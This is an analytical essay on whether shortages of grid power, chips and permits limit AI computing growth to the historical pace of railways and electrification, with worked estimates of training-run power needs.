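# Power, chip and data-center shortages as evidence that AI growth faces the limits of earlier infrastructure

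## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

AI systems run on specialized chips in data centers, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and network links. Companies have been building data centers very fast since 2023, and nearly everything they need has been in short supply somewhere, including grid connections, transformers, gas turbines, memory, finished chips and building permits. Some forecasters infer that AI computing will grow no faster than railways and electric power did. Others expect the shortages to be overcome, either because the builders have the money or because governments want to stay ahead of rivals.

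A campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows what a shortage looks like at one site. The developer Vantage is building four data centers there for the cloud company Oracle and the AI company OpenAI. The campus needs 1.3 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about 750,000 US homes (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). The local grid cannot carry that load. In September 2025 the American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, asked the state regulator for permission to extend it. The plan includes 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded line and four or five substations, and would cost $1.39 to $1.67 billion (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*). ATC's target date for serving the campus was December 2027 (Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

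The project ran into trouble during regulatory review. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026), the commission has 180 days to decide once it finds an application complete, and its chair may add another 180. The review period began on December 15, 2025. TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* reports that ATC then filed 564 more documents, which changed routes, added temporary bypass lines and revised the costs. On August 6, 2026, the commissioners unanimously withdrew their finding that the application was complete and closed the case. They did not deny the project, but ATC had to start again. It did so in mid-September, according to Kiefer's *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (2026). By then Vantage had enclosed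 two of the buildings. TechRadar gives June 2028 for partial power and April 2029 for the full 1.3 GW, but those dates seem to be estimates by the data firm Aterio, not the utility's schedule. TMJ4's *'We won't stop fighting'* reports that the effect on the timeline is not yet clear.

The commission's chair, Summer Strand, blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations". Developers now care a great deal about speed to power, which means how soon a site has usable electricity, not what the electricity costs.

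### A weak claim and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from cases like this. The weak claim is that shortages delay particular sites. The strong claim is that shortages limit the growth of the world's total AI computing to the pace of earlier infrastructure, meaning railways and electrification.

Port Washington is good evidence for the weak claim, but that claim is hard to dispute anyway. If only the weak claim is true, we should expect some finished buildings to lack power, sites with an existing connection to sell at high prices, and builders to send their chips wherever electricity is available. Total computing would keep growing at about its previous rate. If the strong claim is true, other sites would not make up for delays at one. Unused chips would pile up across the industry, or orders for them would fall. Extra spending would raise prices without adding much capacity, and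 growth in total computing would drop into the historical range for infrastructure.

We should expect late projects under either claim, so even a long list of them does little to decide between the two. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, describes a boom that continues while shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. Forecasts that planned capacity won't be built need similar care. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialize in the near term. If the plans would quadruple capacity, from 1 unit to 4, and builders complete half of the addition, capacity still reaches 2.5 units. Whether that counts as slow depends on how inflated the plans were, and first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline.

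The strong claim also has two parts, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that shortages determine how fast total AI computing grows, and the second is that this growth is as slow as that of railways or electric power. For example, shortages might slow the growth of AI computing from a doubling every year to one every two years. That would matter a great deal to investors and forecasters, but the growth might still be fast compared with that of railways.

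### What a data center contains and how to measure it

An AI data center contains racks, tall cabinets that hold servers and networking equipment. The servers carry the AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), with memory nearby. Cooling plant, transformers, batteries and backup generators surround the racks. GPUs use only about 40% of the site's power, according to *AI energy use*, an index of work by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. The rest goes to other computing equipment, cooling and losses. One campus can therefore have two reported sizes. Vantage lists Port Washington at 902 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a GW) of computing load, while utility records list 1.3 GW for the whole site, which is 44% more. Comparisons between sites need to use the same kind of figure for both.

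The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers, constantly exchanging results. Inference is running the finished model for users. It breaks into many separate requests, so operators can spread it over many sites, and some of it belongs near customers so that answers arrive quickly. A large training run is easiest in one place, which makes it more exposed to a local power shortage. This exposure may not be permanent. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

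Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, and large amounts are measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. This difference matters because a grid needs enough lines and power plants for the hour of highest demand, and it has some spare capacity in most other hours. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant whom Osmonbekov interviewed, describes provisional connections that let the utility interrupt a data center's supply when the grid is strained. A data center with such a connection may give up little energy over a year and still let the utility avoid much of the new construction it would otherwise need.

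The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

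Since sites contain different chips, analysts convert each site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* uses Epoch AI's conversion to rank sites and puts the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.1 million. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so computing could grow somewhat even with a fixed supply of power, as owners replaced old chips. The strong claim is about computing, so measuring only gigawatts will understate how fast computing grows.

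Lead time is the time between ordering something, or deciding to build it, and its delivery. *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) quotes a spokesman for the developer Digital Realty, who calls a three-year wait for electricity typical of most of the United States. Companies usually ask for two years, according to an insurance executive in Osmonbekov's article.

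Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power plants. Digital Realty's fully outfitted US data centers cost about $13.3 million per megawatt, and the empty shell accounts for 20% to 25% of that. At that rate, a 48 MW building would cost about $640 million, including $130 to $160 million for the shell. This may help explain why developers build shells before they have power, since the shell is the cheaper part and being late costs them more than being early.

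A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The strong claim takes its numbers from railways and electric power. Todd Buchholz, whose argument The Week summarizes, uses computing hardware instead and reaches nearly the opposite forecast. He points out that a computer filled a house in 1946 and now fits in a hand, and he expects the land, electricity and equipment behind each unit of machine intelligence to shrink likewise. A data center's chips resemble earlier computers and its power supply resembles earlier power supplies, so the right reference class depends on which part is the bottleneck.

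### Three things called physical limits

Writers on this subject use "physical limit" for at least three different situations. One is a resource that runs out, such as a gas field. This is the only one of the three that is a limit in the strict sense, because no amount of time or money can increase the total available.

A supply that can expand only slowly limits the rate of growth but not its final level. In Santa Clara, California, Gittelsohn and Ma found two data centers, each planned for 48 MW, standing empty in November 2025. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019. The city's utility could still add capacity, but only so much per year, and it was spending $450 million on an upgrade that it expected to finish in 2028. Such limits can loosen as suppliers build factories and train workers, and forecasters disagree in large part about how quickly that will happen.

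Another kind of shortage is permission that somebody withholds. Port Washington belongs mostly here, although the line will also take time to build once ATC has approval. So does Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where regulators blocked a gas pipeline and the company issued a force majeure notice, a legal step that excuses a party from a contract after events beyond its control. Decisions about permission can change suddenly in either direction, so historical growth rates are a poor guide to them. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months, then resumed and soon approved about 5 GW.

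None of these cases involves a resource that has run out. The strong claim could still be true, because slow supplies and refusals could together hold growth down for a decade. But the claim has to be about rates of supply and decisions, and someone defending it needs to explain why the rates will not improve.

### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input that sets the pace: more of it would raise output at once, and more of any other input would not. Take a site with chips that would draw 100 MW, a grid connection for 60 MW and permits for 200 MW, all counted as power for the whole site. What it can run is the smallest of the three:

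min(100, 60, 200) = 60 MW

The grid connection is the binding constraint. Adding 10 MW of connection raises the site from 60 MW to 70 MW, while adding 10 MW of chips or permits leaves it at 60 MW. After 40 MW of added connection, the site runs at 100 MW and chips become the binding constraint, so more connection has no effect until more chips arrive. Permits limit the site only once connection and chips both reach 200 MW.

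The extra 40 MW could come from the grid or from on-site generation, meaning electricity made at the data center. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the company Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant at its campus in Abilene, Texas, while it waited for more grid capacity. The site was short of grid power but kept running on a mix of grid and gas power.

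Scarcity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Long waits and high prices for transformers show that buyers want more than factories can make, but not that transformers determine how fast AI grows, because data centers that lack transformers may also lack chips.

The example also shows how the weak claim can be true while the strong claim is false. Suppose the owner moves the 40 MW of idle chips to a second site with 40 MW of spare connection capacity. The original site is still as short of power as before, and a reporter who visits will find empty halls. But 100 MW of chips are running across the two sites, the same as if there had been no shortage. The total falls only when no other site has room, and power then limits the industry as a whole.

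### Who expects what

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is plausible that AI progress will slow by 2030 because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate. There are four main positions on the narrower question of the infrastructure build-out.

The first is that power will stop AI growth. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that growth in demand for power could halt new construction by 2030, while shortages of chips and memory ease by late 2027 or early 2028. The tenfold figure appears to be a ratio of growth rates. Since 2000, data centers' demand for power has grown 19% a year and the grid's capacity 2%. But data centers took only 5% of that capacity in 2025, so a 19% rise in their demand equals about 1% of the grid's capacity, half of what the grid adds in a year.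 At the same rates, data centers would absorb all of the grid's growth once their share passed 10.5%, which would happen around 2030. So the date is not absurd, but it assumes that the grid never grows faster than 2% a year and that builders find no electricity elsewhere.

Others expect the obstacle to be chips, or the specialized memory and assembly that go into them. For them to be right, the shortages would have to last beyond the dates just given, or demand would have to exceed what the new factories can supply.

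A third group focuses on local consent. In Utah, opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of Stratos, a campus that at its full 9 GW would use more electricity than the whole state does now. But local refusal is not always final. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's deal with a data center developer by 1,469 to 331, and Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* reports that the state approved the project's gas plant sixteen days later.

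The remaining position is that none of these will stop the build-out before 2030. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI have defended part of this position, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Their argument concerns electricity in the United States, and the full position also requires that chips and consent not run out.

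## Set the comparison with railways and electrification

The strong claim depends on comparing AI's growth with a historical rate, and the history of railways and electric power provides several. Britain's railway network grew by 35% in 1848 but by an average of less than 5% a year in the 1850s, so the choice of figure largely determines the conclusion. A historical growth rate is of little use without the quantity it refers to, the years it covers and some idea of how close the system was to its final size.

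The cases here are British railways in the 1840s, American railways from 1865 to 1900, American electric power in two long periods, and American gas-fired power stations around 2000. All were large expansions, and the set leaves out technologies that failed, so these cases grew faster than infrastructure in general. But an upper limit drawn from history should come from the fast cases.

### The British railway boom

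At the height of the Railway Mania, British investors spent a share of national output on railways equivalent to more than $1 trillion a year in the United States of 2009, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Nearly all of the money came from private individuals. The mileages and sums of money below are Odlyzko's, and the percentages follow from them.

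| Year | Miles in service | Growth on previous year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 5% | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 2,148 | 5% | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 14% | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 3,036 | 24% | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 30% | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 35% | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% |
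| 1850 | 6,621 | 10% | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

The network tripled from 1844 to 1850, growing about 21% a year. Railway investment rose almost ninefold in the three years to 1847, when it made up half of all investment in the country. In a later paper, Odlyzko puts the capital investment of this mania, and of another in the 1860s, at 15% to 20% of GDP. The shares for the three peak years in the table add up to 18%.

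Individual railway lines were slow to build. Workers took five years in the 1830s to build the 112-mile London and Birmingham Railway, almost entirely by hand. The network could grow much faster because many companies were building at the same time. A long construction time for each project delays the start of growth in the total but does not cap its rate.

Companies left a large part of the authorised mileage unbuilt. Odlyzko says they had completed about 60% of almost 12,000 miles by 1852, but the 12,000 seems to include the 2,000 miles already in service in 1843. The approvals of 1844 to 1848 came to 9,768 miles, and the network grew by 5,292 miles between 1843 and 1852, so the built share of the new approvals was nearer 54%. Some of the rest may have opened later, so the share never built was probably below 46%.

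Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may materialize in the near term. Britain had a shortfall of about the same size in its planned railways while its rail network grew to 3.6 times its length in nine years.

### What set the pace in Britain

Each railway line needed an act of Parliament, because the company needed the power to force landowners to sell. Landowners dominated Parliament and insisted on extensive hearings. The session ran from about February to July or August, and promoters had to deposit their plans by the previous 30 November or wait another year.

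The need for parliamentary approval did not put a hard limit on railway growth, because Parliament kept up with the rush of proposals. Promoters submitted about 800 schemes for the 1846 session, and Parliament approved lines with more than twice the total length of the 1843 network. After that, companies held more permissions than they used, so more acts would not have produced more track.

Sceptics at the time worried about finding enough labor, horses, rails and locomotives. If those supplies had been fixed, the extra money would have raised wages and iron prices, and the mileage opened each year would have stayed about the same. Instead, it rose from 104 miles in 1844 to 1,400 in 1848. Shortages may well have delayed particular lines and may explain part of the cost overruns, which averaged about 50%, but they did not keep total construction near its old level.

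Capital comes closest to being the binding constraint after 1846. Investors paid for railway shares in instalments, and companies issued a "call" for each one as construction went on. By the end of 1845 some shareholders were already worried about meeting their calls. A financial panic followed in the autumn of 1847, and many people blamed it partly on the railways' demand for money. Investment fell by a quarter in 1848, and by 1850 it was 70% below its peak.

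Odlyzko traces the investors' losses to a problem that began before the panic. Revenues on the new lines were 30% to 40% below projections, even though the projections had not been generous. Companies kept building for a while because a finished line with poor returns was better than an abandoned one with none. Most sceptics had asked whether the country could build the railways, and very few had asked whether there would be enough traffic, which turned out to be the main problem. Demand could fall short in a similar way in any boom, and a survey of suppliers would not reveal it.

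### Grübler's measure and the American railways

Percentage growth falls as a network fills up, so it helps to have a measure of the whole process. Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, counts the years that an infrastructure takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent, and writes this as Δt. He usually fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, is steepest in the middle and levels off. If F is the share of the final extent reached by year t, the curve is

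F / (1 − F) = e^(a(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the year the network reaches half its final extent, and a sets how steep the curve is. The left side rises 81-fold, from 1/9 at 10% to 9 at 90%, so Δt = ln 81 / a, or about 4.39 / a. The growth rate is a(1 − F), which falls as F rises.

Grübler's figures for the United States are below, with the growth rates that a logistic curve implies.

| Infrastructure | Δt | Annual growth at 10% of final extent | Annual growth at 50% |
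|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | about 30 years | 13% | 7% |
| Railways | 55 years | 7% | 4% |
| Surfaced roads | 65 years | 6% | 3% |

Railways elsewhere took about as long. Grübler finds 47 years for France, 52 for Austria-Hungary, and 57 for Germany and for the world as a whole. Tsarist Russia took 37, which fits his general finding that countries that started late built faster but ended with thinner networks.

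American railways followed Grübler's curve fairly well. Official counts show about 35,000 miles in 1865, 93,000 in 1880, 164,000 in 1890 and 193,000 in 1900, which is growth of 5% a year. The curve, which has its midpoint in 1891, gives about 36,000 miles for 1865, 95,000 for 1880 and 220,000 for 1900. It is too high for 1900 because building slumped in the depression that began in 1893. The network grew by almost 6% a year in the 1880s but by less than 2% a year in the 1890s.

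The idea of slow infrastructure probably comes from these long durations. Forecasters should be careful with them, partly because measuring them requires knowing the final extent, which nobody knows during construction. In September 1843 *The Economist* wrote that most of the great lines in England already existed. The British network was then about 2,000 miles long, a tenth of the roughly 20,000 it eventually reached.

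The other reason is that growth can be very fast in some years even when it is slow on average. Britain's Δt was 57 years. A logistic curve with that Δt would predict growth of about 7% a year from the 10% point, which Britain passed in about 1843. The actual rate from 1844 to 1850 was three times as high, and slower growth later offset this. (Grübler uses a different curve for Britain, which rises more steeply at the start.) For a forecast that runs to 2030, the possibility of a similar burst matters more than how long the full build-out will take.

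### Electric power and the reverse salient

American power stations, including those that factories ran for themselves, increased their output from about 6 TWh in 1902 to 115 TWh in 1930, or 11% a year, according to official statistics. The growth rate fell from about 15% a year in the first decade to 7% in the 1920s. From 1945 to 1973, output grew 7% a year, from about 271 TWh to about 1,860 TWh. At that rate it doubled about every ten years, which few physical systems have done for so long from such a large base.

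Before either period began, the industry could send power only short distances. Thomas Edison's first stations, from 1882, supplied direct current at about 110 volts, and much of the energy turned into heat in the wires. According to The Roots of Progress, this confined the system to a radius of about half a mile, so it made sense only in dense city districts.

*Networks of power*, Thomas Hughes's history of electrification from 1880 to 1930, uses the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags behind the rest of a system and holds it back. Rough Type's *Reverse salients* traces the phrase to military jargon for a section of an advancing force that had fallen behind the front. Engineers and investors concentrate on the lagging part, and once they solve its problem, the system advances again until another part lags.

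One of Hughes's cases is the distance problem, which was hard to solve because the loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Power is voltage times current, so doubling the voltage delivers the same power with half the current and a quarter of the loss. Alternatively, the builder can accept the original loss and use a quarter of the copper.

Edison's three-wire system used this fact. It joined two 110-volt circuits so that they shared a middle wire, with 220 volts between the outer two. If each of the three wires has a quarter of the old cross-section, together they contain 3 × ¼ = ¾ of a unit of copper, compared with 2 units in the old pair, a saving of 62.5%.

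The gain in distance was much smaller. At a fixed percentage loss, a line twice as long needs wire with twice the cross-section, so it takes four times the copper. Edison's 62.5% reduction in the copper needed at any given distance therefore let the same amount of copper reach only about 1.6 times as far, which eased the problem but didn't remove it.

Alternating current removed this limit because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the copper needed to a hundredth, or lets the same amount of copper reach ten times as far. Engineers in London, Budapest and the United States were working on practical transformers in the early 1880s, and George Westinghouse introduced a commercial network in 1886, four years after Edison's first stations. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020),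 a summary of the book, notes that independent inventors often solved such problems at the same time.

The later delays had other causes. Piston steam engines were nearing their largest practical size when utilities began replacing them with turbines soon after 1900. Each isolated station needed its own reserve capacity until companies linked them with high-voltage lines. After 1945, larger generating units and higher voltages kept lowering the cost of electricity for about two decades. Growth slowed after 1973, when fuel had become expensive and demand was rising more slowly.

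A list of current shortages is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because a shortage attracts the money and engineers that may end it. How much weaker is hard to say, because historians mostly write about the reverse salients that somebody corrected, and some lasted a very long time. Grübler points out that even ambitious road-building programs could do little about the slow speed of road transport as long as horses pulled the wagons. The remedy was the internal combustion engine. The idea also does not cover permission, because engineers cannot invent a way to make a regulator or a village agree.

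### The American gas-plant boom

A more recent case comes from the American power industry itself. According to official statistics, developers nearly doubled gas-fired generating capacity from about 195 GW at the end of 1999 to about 371 GW at the end of 2004, a growth rate of 14% a year. The net increase in 2002 alone was about 60 GW.

Reforms in the 1990s had opened wholesale electricity markets to independent companies, which could raise money and build without first getting a state regulator's approval to charge customers for the plant. They bought standard turbines and looked for sites close to existing gas pipelines and transmission lines. As with the British railways, poor returns ended the expansion. There were too many plants, gas became more expensive, the margin on selling power shrank, and several of the builders went bankrupt.

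This case shows that American industry has, within living memory, added tens of gigawatts of generating equipment in a year, but not that the whole electricity system can grow at 14%. Total generating capacity rose by about 4% a year over the same period, and the new plants relied on pipelines and power lines that earlier generations had built. One branch of a large system can grow much faster than the whole, as long as it can use spare capacity in the other parts. The same may be true of data centers, which took only 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025.

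### What the reference class yields

| Case | What grew | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1833–1843 | miles in service | 26% | 3 years |
| British railways, 1844–1850 | miles in service | 21% | 4 years |
| British railways, 1850–1860 | miles in service | 5% | 15 years |
| American railways, 1865–1900 | miles of line | 5% | 14 years |
| American electricity, 1902–1930 | energy generated | 11% | 7 years |
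| American electricity, 1945–1973 | energy generated | 7% | 10 years |
| American gas plants, 1999–2004 | generating capacity | 14% | 5 years |

In the table, long expansions grew by roughly 5% to 15% a year, and booms that started from a small base grew by roughly 20% to 25%. Saying that AI will grow no faster than railways did is therefore imprecise without naming the railways and the period, because it could mean doubling every three years or every fifteen.

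The comparison should also match miles of track with megawatts of data center, since both measure how much has been built, rather than with FLOP, which measure what the equipment does. Suppose that data center power grows by 20% a year, about as fast as the British network in the late 1840s, and that each watt supports 40% more computing every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for AI hardware. Computing then grows by 68% a year (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). Construction in this example is proceeding at the historical pace, and more efficient hardware accounts for the rest of the growth. Comparing the 68% with the railways' 21% would therefore wrongly suggest that AI has broken the historical pattern.

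One could instead compare output, such as computing and railway traffic. This would change little for the British railways, because from 1844 to 1860 mileage grew 4.9-fold and total revenue 5.3-fold, so revenue per mile hardly changed. (Revenue is an imperfect measure of traffic, because fares changed.) But a megawatt of new AI chips does far more computing than a megawatt of old ones, so slow construction does not by itself imply slow growth in computing. The strong claim also requires either construction slow enough to outweigh the improvement in chips, or an argument that the improvement will stop.

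The comparison should also match authorised miles with announced gigawatts, and opened miles with gigawatts in operation. Otherwise, the 46% of British approvals that companies had not built by 1852 would count as growth. World totals for AI should be compared with world totals for railways, and national figures with national figures, because one country's boom is almost by definition faster than the world average.

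### Sites and networks

Some people reject the comparison altogether because a data center is a single site, and its owner can put it where there is already power. A railway has to reach the towns it serves, and a gap in the middle of a line can make the rest nearly worthless. Electrification had to reach every home and factory. A few dozen very large data centers might be enough, and if one county refused, the developer would just go to another.

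There is a good deal of truth in this, because freedom to move clearly helps with local obstacles. Grübler himself notes that canals, railways and roads follow steady curves because they take so long to build and abandon, while air routes, which airlines can open and close easily, grow much more erratically. The owners of the gas plants of 2000 could also choose their sites, and those plants went up faster than the American railways or the power system as a whole.

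However, early railways and electric power resembled this more than the objection assumes, because they also started where building was easy. British railway promoters chose the routes that looked most profitable, and Edison's early stations were unconnected and served the richest parts of cities. Edison and his two main competitors had installed more than 1,100 central stations by 1891, long before there was anything like a national grid.

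Moving a site also doesn't ease shortages of inputs that every site needs. A developer who leaves Wisconsin for Texas still needs transformers, chips and electricians, as do developers already in Texas. Places with spare power are limited too. Once they are full, the next campus needs new lines and power stations, as the one in Port Washington does, so it still depends on a network. I therefore expect the objection to hold best in the first years of a boom and to weaken as the total load grows. It is a reason to give more weight to the gas plants and less to the American railways, but not to discard the reference class.

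### Building power systems and learning to use them

Electrification has a reputation for slowness partly because factories took a long time to make good use of electric motors, which is a different question from how fast the power supply could grow. The economic historian Warren Devine described the factories' changeover in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a steam-powered American factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The greater benefit came later, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and more than half by about 1920.

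In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. The large gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power stations. His argument is about how long firms take to reorganize around a new technology, and it may well apply to AI.

A forecaster who cites the forty years as the time it takes to build a power system is confusing construction with adoption, which required factories to learn how to use electricity well. Electricity generation grew by about 15% a year between 1902 and 1912, when most factories had yet to rearrange their floors. In the meantime, utilities also sold power for street railways and lighting. Adoption and construction can still affect each other's speed, because customers who learn slowly may pay too little to justify the next round of building.

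## Work out how much power and how many chips continued growth needs

Researchers usually measure AI's growth in FLOP, so comparing it with railways in megawatts requires a conversion. The calculation is short, and most of the disagreement about AI's future power use comes from a few of its inputs.

### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips in a training run follows from its size, its length and the speed of each chip:

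chips = total FLOP / (run length in seconds × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper Epoch AI prepared with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that most large runs reach only 30% to 40%.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

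5 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 165,300 chips

Site power is the number of chips times the watts per chip, where the watts include each chip's share of servers, cooling and electrical losses. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, give about 131 MW for a site with 100,000 H100s, or 1.31 kW per chip:

165,300 × 1.31 kW ≈ 217 MW

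The estimate starts from servers that hold eight H100s and draw at most 8.5 kW, so the 12,500 servers in a site of 100,000 chips need up to 106 MW. A 5% safety margin raises this to 112 MW, and the remaining 17% or so covers cooling and other overhead in nearly the worst hours of the year. The result is the design load that the power supply must be able to meet. Average use is lower because the servers average 7.3 kW during training. The run in the example would average at most about 177 MW and use about 0.4 TWh over its 100 days.

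The power estimate could be off by perhaps a quarter even when the size of the run is known. Utilisation of 30% instead of 35% raises it to 253 MW, and 40% lowers it to 190 MW. EPRI's figure of about 1.5 kW per H100 gives 248 MW. The choice of chip matters more. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, is about 2.27 times as fast, so the same run needs about 73,000 of them, which would draw about 146 MW at EPRI's figure of nearly 2 kW each.

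We can roughly check the formulas against a known training run. The AI company xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis on at least 100,000 H100s. EPRI estimates that the run used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over perhaps 120 days, and that the site's peak capacity was around 150 MW. The formulas give 110,000 chips and 144 MW, which is close. However, the FLOP estimate may itself depend on the size of the cluster, so the agreement on chips is weaker evidence than it seems.

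The growth rates below come from models released up to 2025, because no public compute estimate appears to exist for the closed models of 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI overview from July, still uses Grok 4, released a year earlier, as its example of a training run. The compute used in the largest runs may have risen above or fallen below the trend since 2025.

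### Why the processors take only about 40%

An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts, a little over half of the 1.31 kW in the calculation above. The 40% that Epoch AI gives for newer systems comes from multiplying three overheads:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

The factor of 1.53 covers the rest of each server, including its general-purpose processors, storage and the links between chips. The 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. The 1.4 covers cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Multiplying the three shows that a site needs 2.44 watts for each watt its GPUs draw, so the GPUs use 41% of the site's power. The rest of the servers use about 22%, the other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses nearly 29%.

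Epoch AI took the two computing factors from Nvidia's designs for its GB200 systems, and the building factor from two industry estimates, 1.44 and 1.35. The building factor applies at peak load, and annual averages are lower. EPRI reports averages of less than 1.3 for the large cloud companies' AI sites and 1.1 for Google. Newkirk and colleagues also assume that each site has the most efficient cooling for its climate, which partly explains why their overhead is smaller. Real sites will vary, since one type of chiller can be twice as efficient as another.

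Most future energy savings will have to come from chips, because better buildings can't save much more. According to EPRI, eliminating all cooling and electrical overhead would cut Google's electricity use by about 9%, and that of less efficient cloud companies by about 20%. Eliminating the overhead inside servers would save as much as two to three years of normal chip improvement.

### How fast power has to grow

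If utilisation and overhead stay the same, the power for the largest run grows at this rate:

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × growth in run length)

Efficiency here means FLOP per second per watt. More efficient chips do the same work with less power. A longer run spreads the work over more days, so it needs fewer chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the compute for training frontier models, the largest of their time, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, and training runs have lengthened by 26% a year. With fourfold growth in compute,

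4 / (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27

so the power for the largest run more than doubles every year. If runs stop getting longer, the answer becomes 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.86. Fivefold growth in compute gives 2.83 with lengthening runs and 3.57 without. The difference compounds quickly. After five years, a developer whose runs had stayed the same length would need about three times as much power as one whose runs had kept lengthening (1.26⁵ ≈ 3.2).

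Training runs can't lengthen by 26% a year for long. Several recent runs took around 100 days, and at that rate they would reach 400 days within six years. EPRI cites a 2022 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. The practical limit is probably lower, since leading developers have been releasing new models every few months.

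Epoch AI has measured power growth directly, using developers' hardware disclosures. The power for frontier runs grew 2.1-fold a year over about 15 years (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.3), slightly slower than the calculated 2.27. EPRI attributes the gap to differences between the datasets. Run length probably explains much of it, because the calculation's 26% annual growth in run length covers notable models in general, while frontier runs have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018. That 50% and the 4.2-fold annual compute growth of frontier models over the same period give 4.2 / (1.4 × 1.5) = 2.0, so the measured rate is between the two results.

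If training runs reach a limit on their length, power may not have to grow faster, because developers might accept slower growth in compute. If power kept growing 2.1-fold a year and chips kept improving by 40% a year, compute would grow 2.1 × 1.4 ≈ 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold. So even if power grows on its old trend, that doesn't show that compute does too.

### The largest training run in 2030

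EPRI's paper projects that the largest run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The projection uses the same formula, but with a range for each input:

| Input | Annual growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6- to 4.9-fold | Trend for frontier models since 2018 |
| Hardware efficiency | 33% to 52% | Past improvement in chips, with or without a change of number format |
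| Run length | 10% to 20% | Judgment that the earlier 25% to 50% cannot last |

The 33% is the average of two estimates, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used ones. The 52% assumes that developers also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over five years, which could in theory double the computing per watt because less precise numbers take less work to process.

A computer program then drew values at random from these ranges many times and applied the formula to each draw. The median result was growth of 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. EPRI's trend line stands at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, which reproduces the published range:

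80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4 GW
80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16 GW

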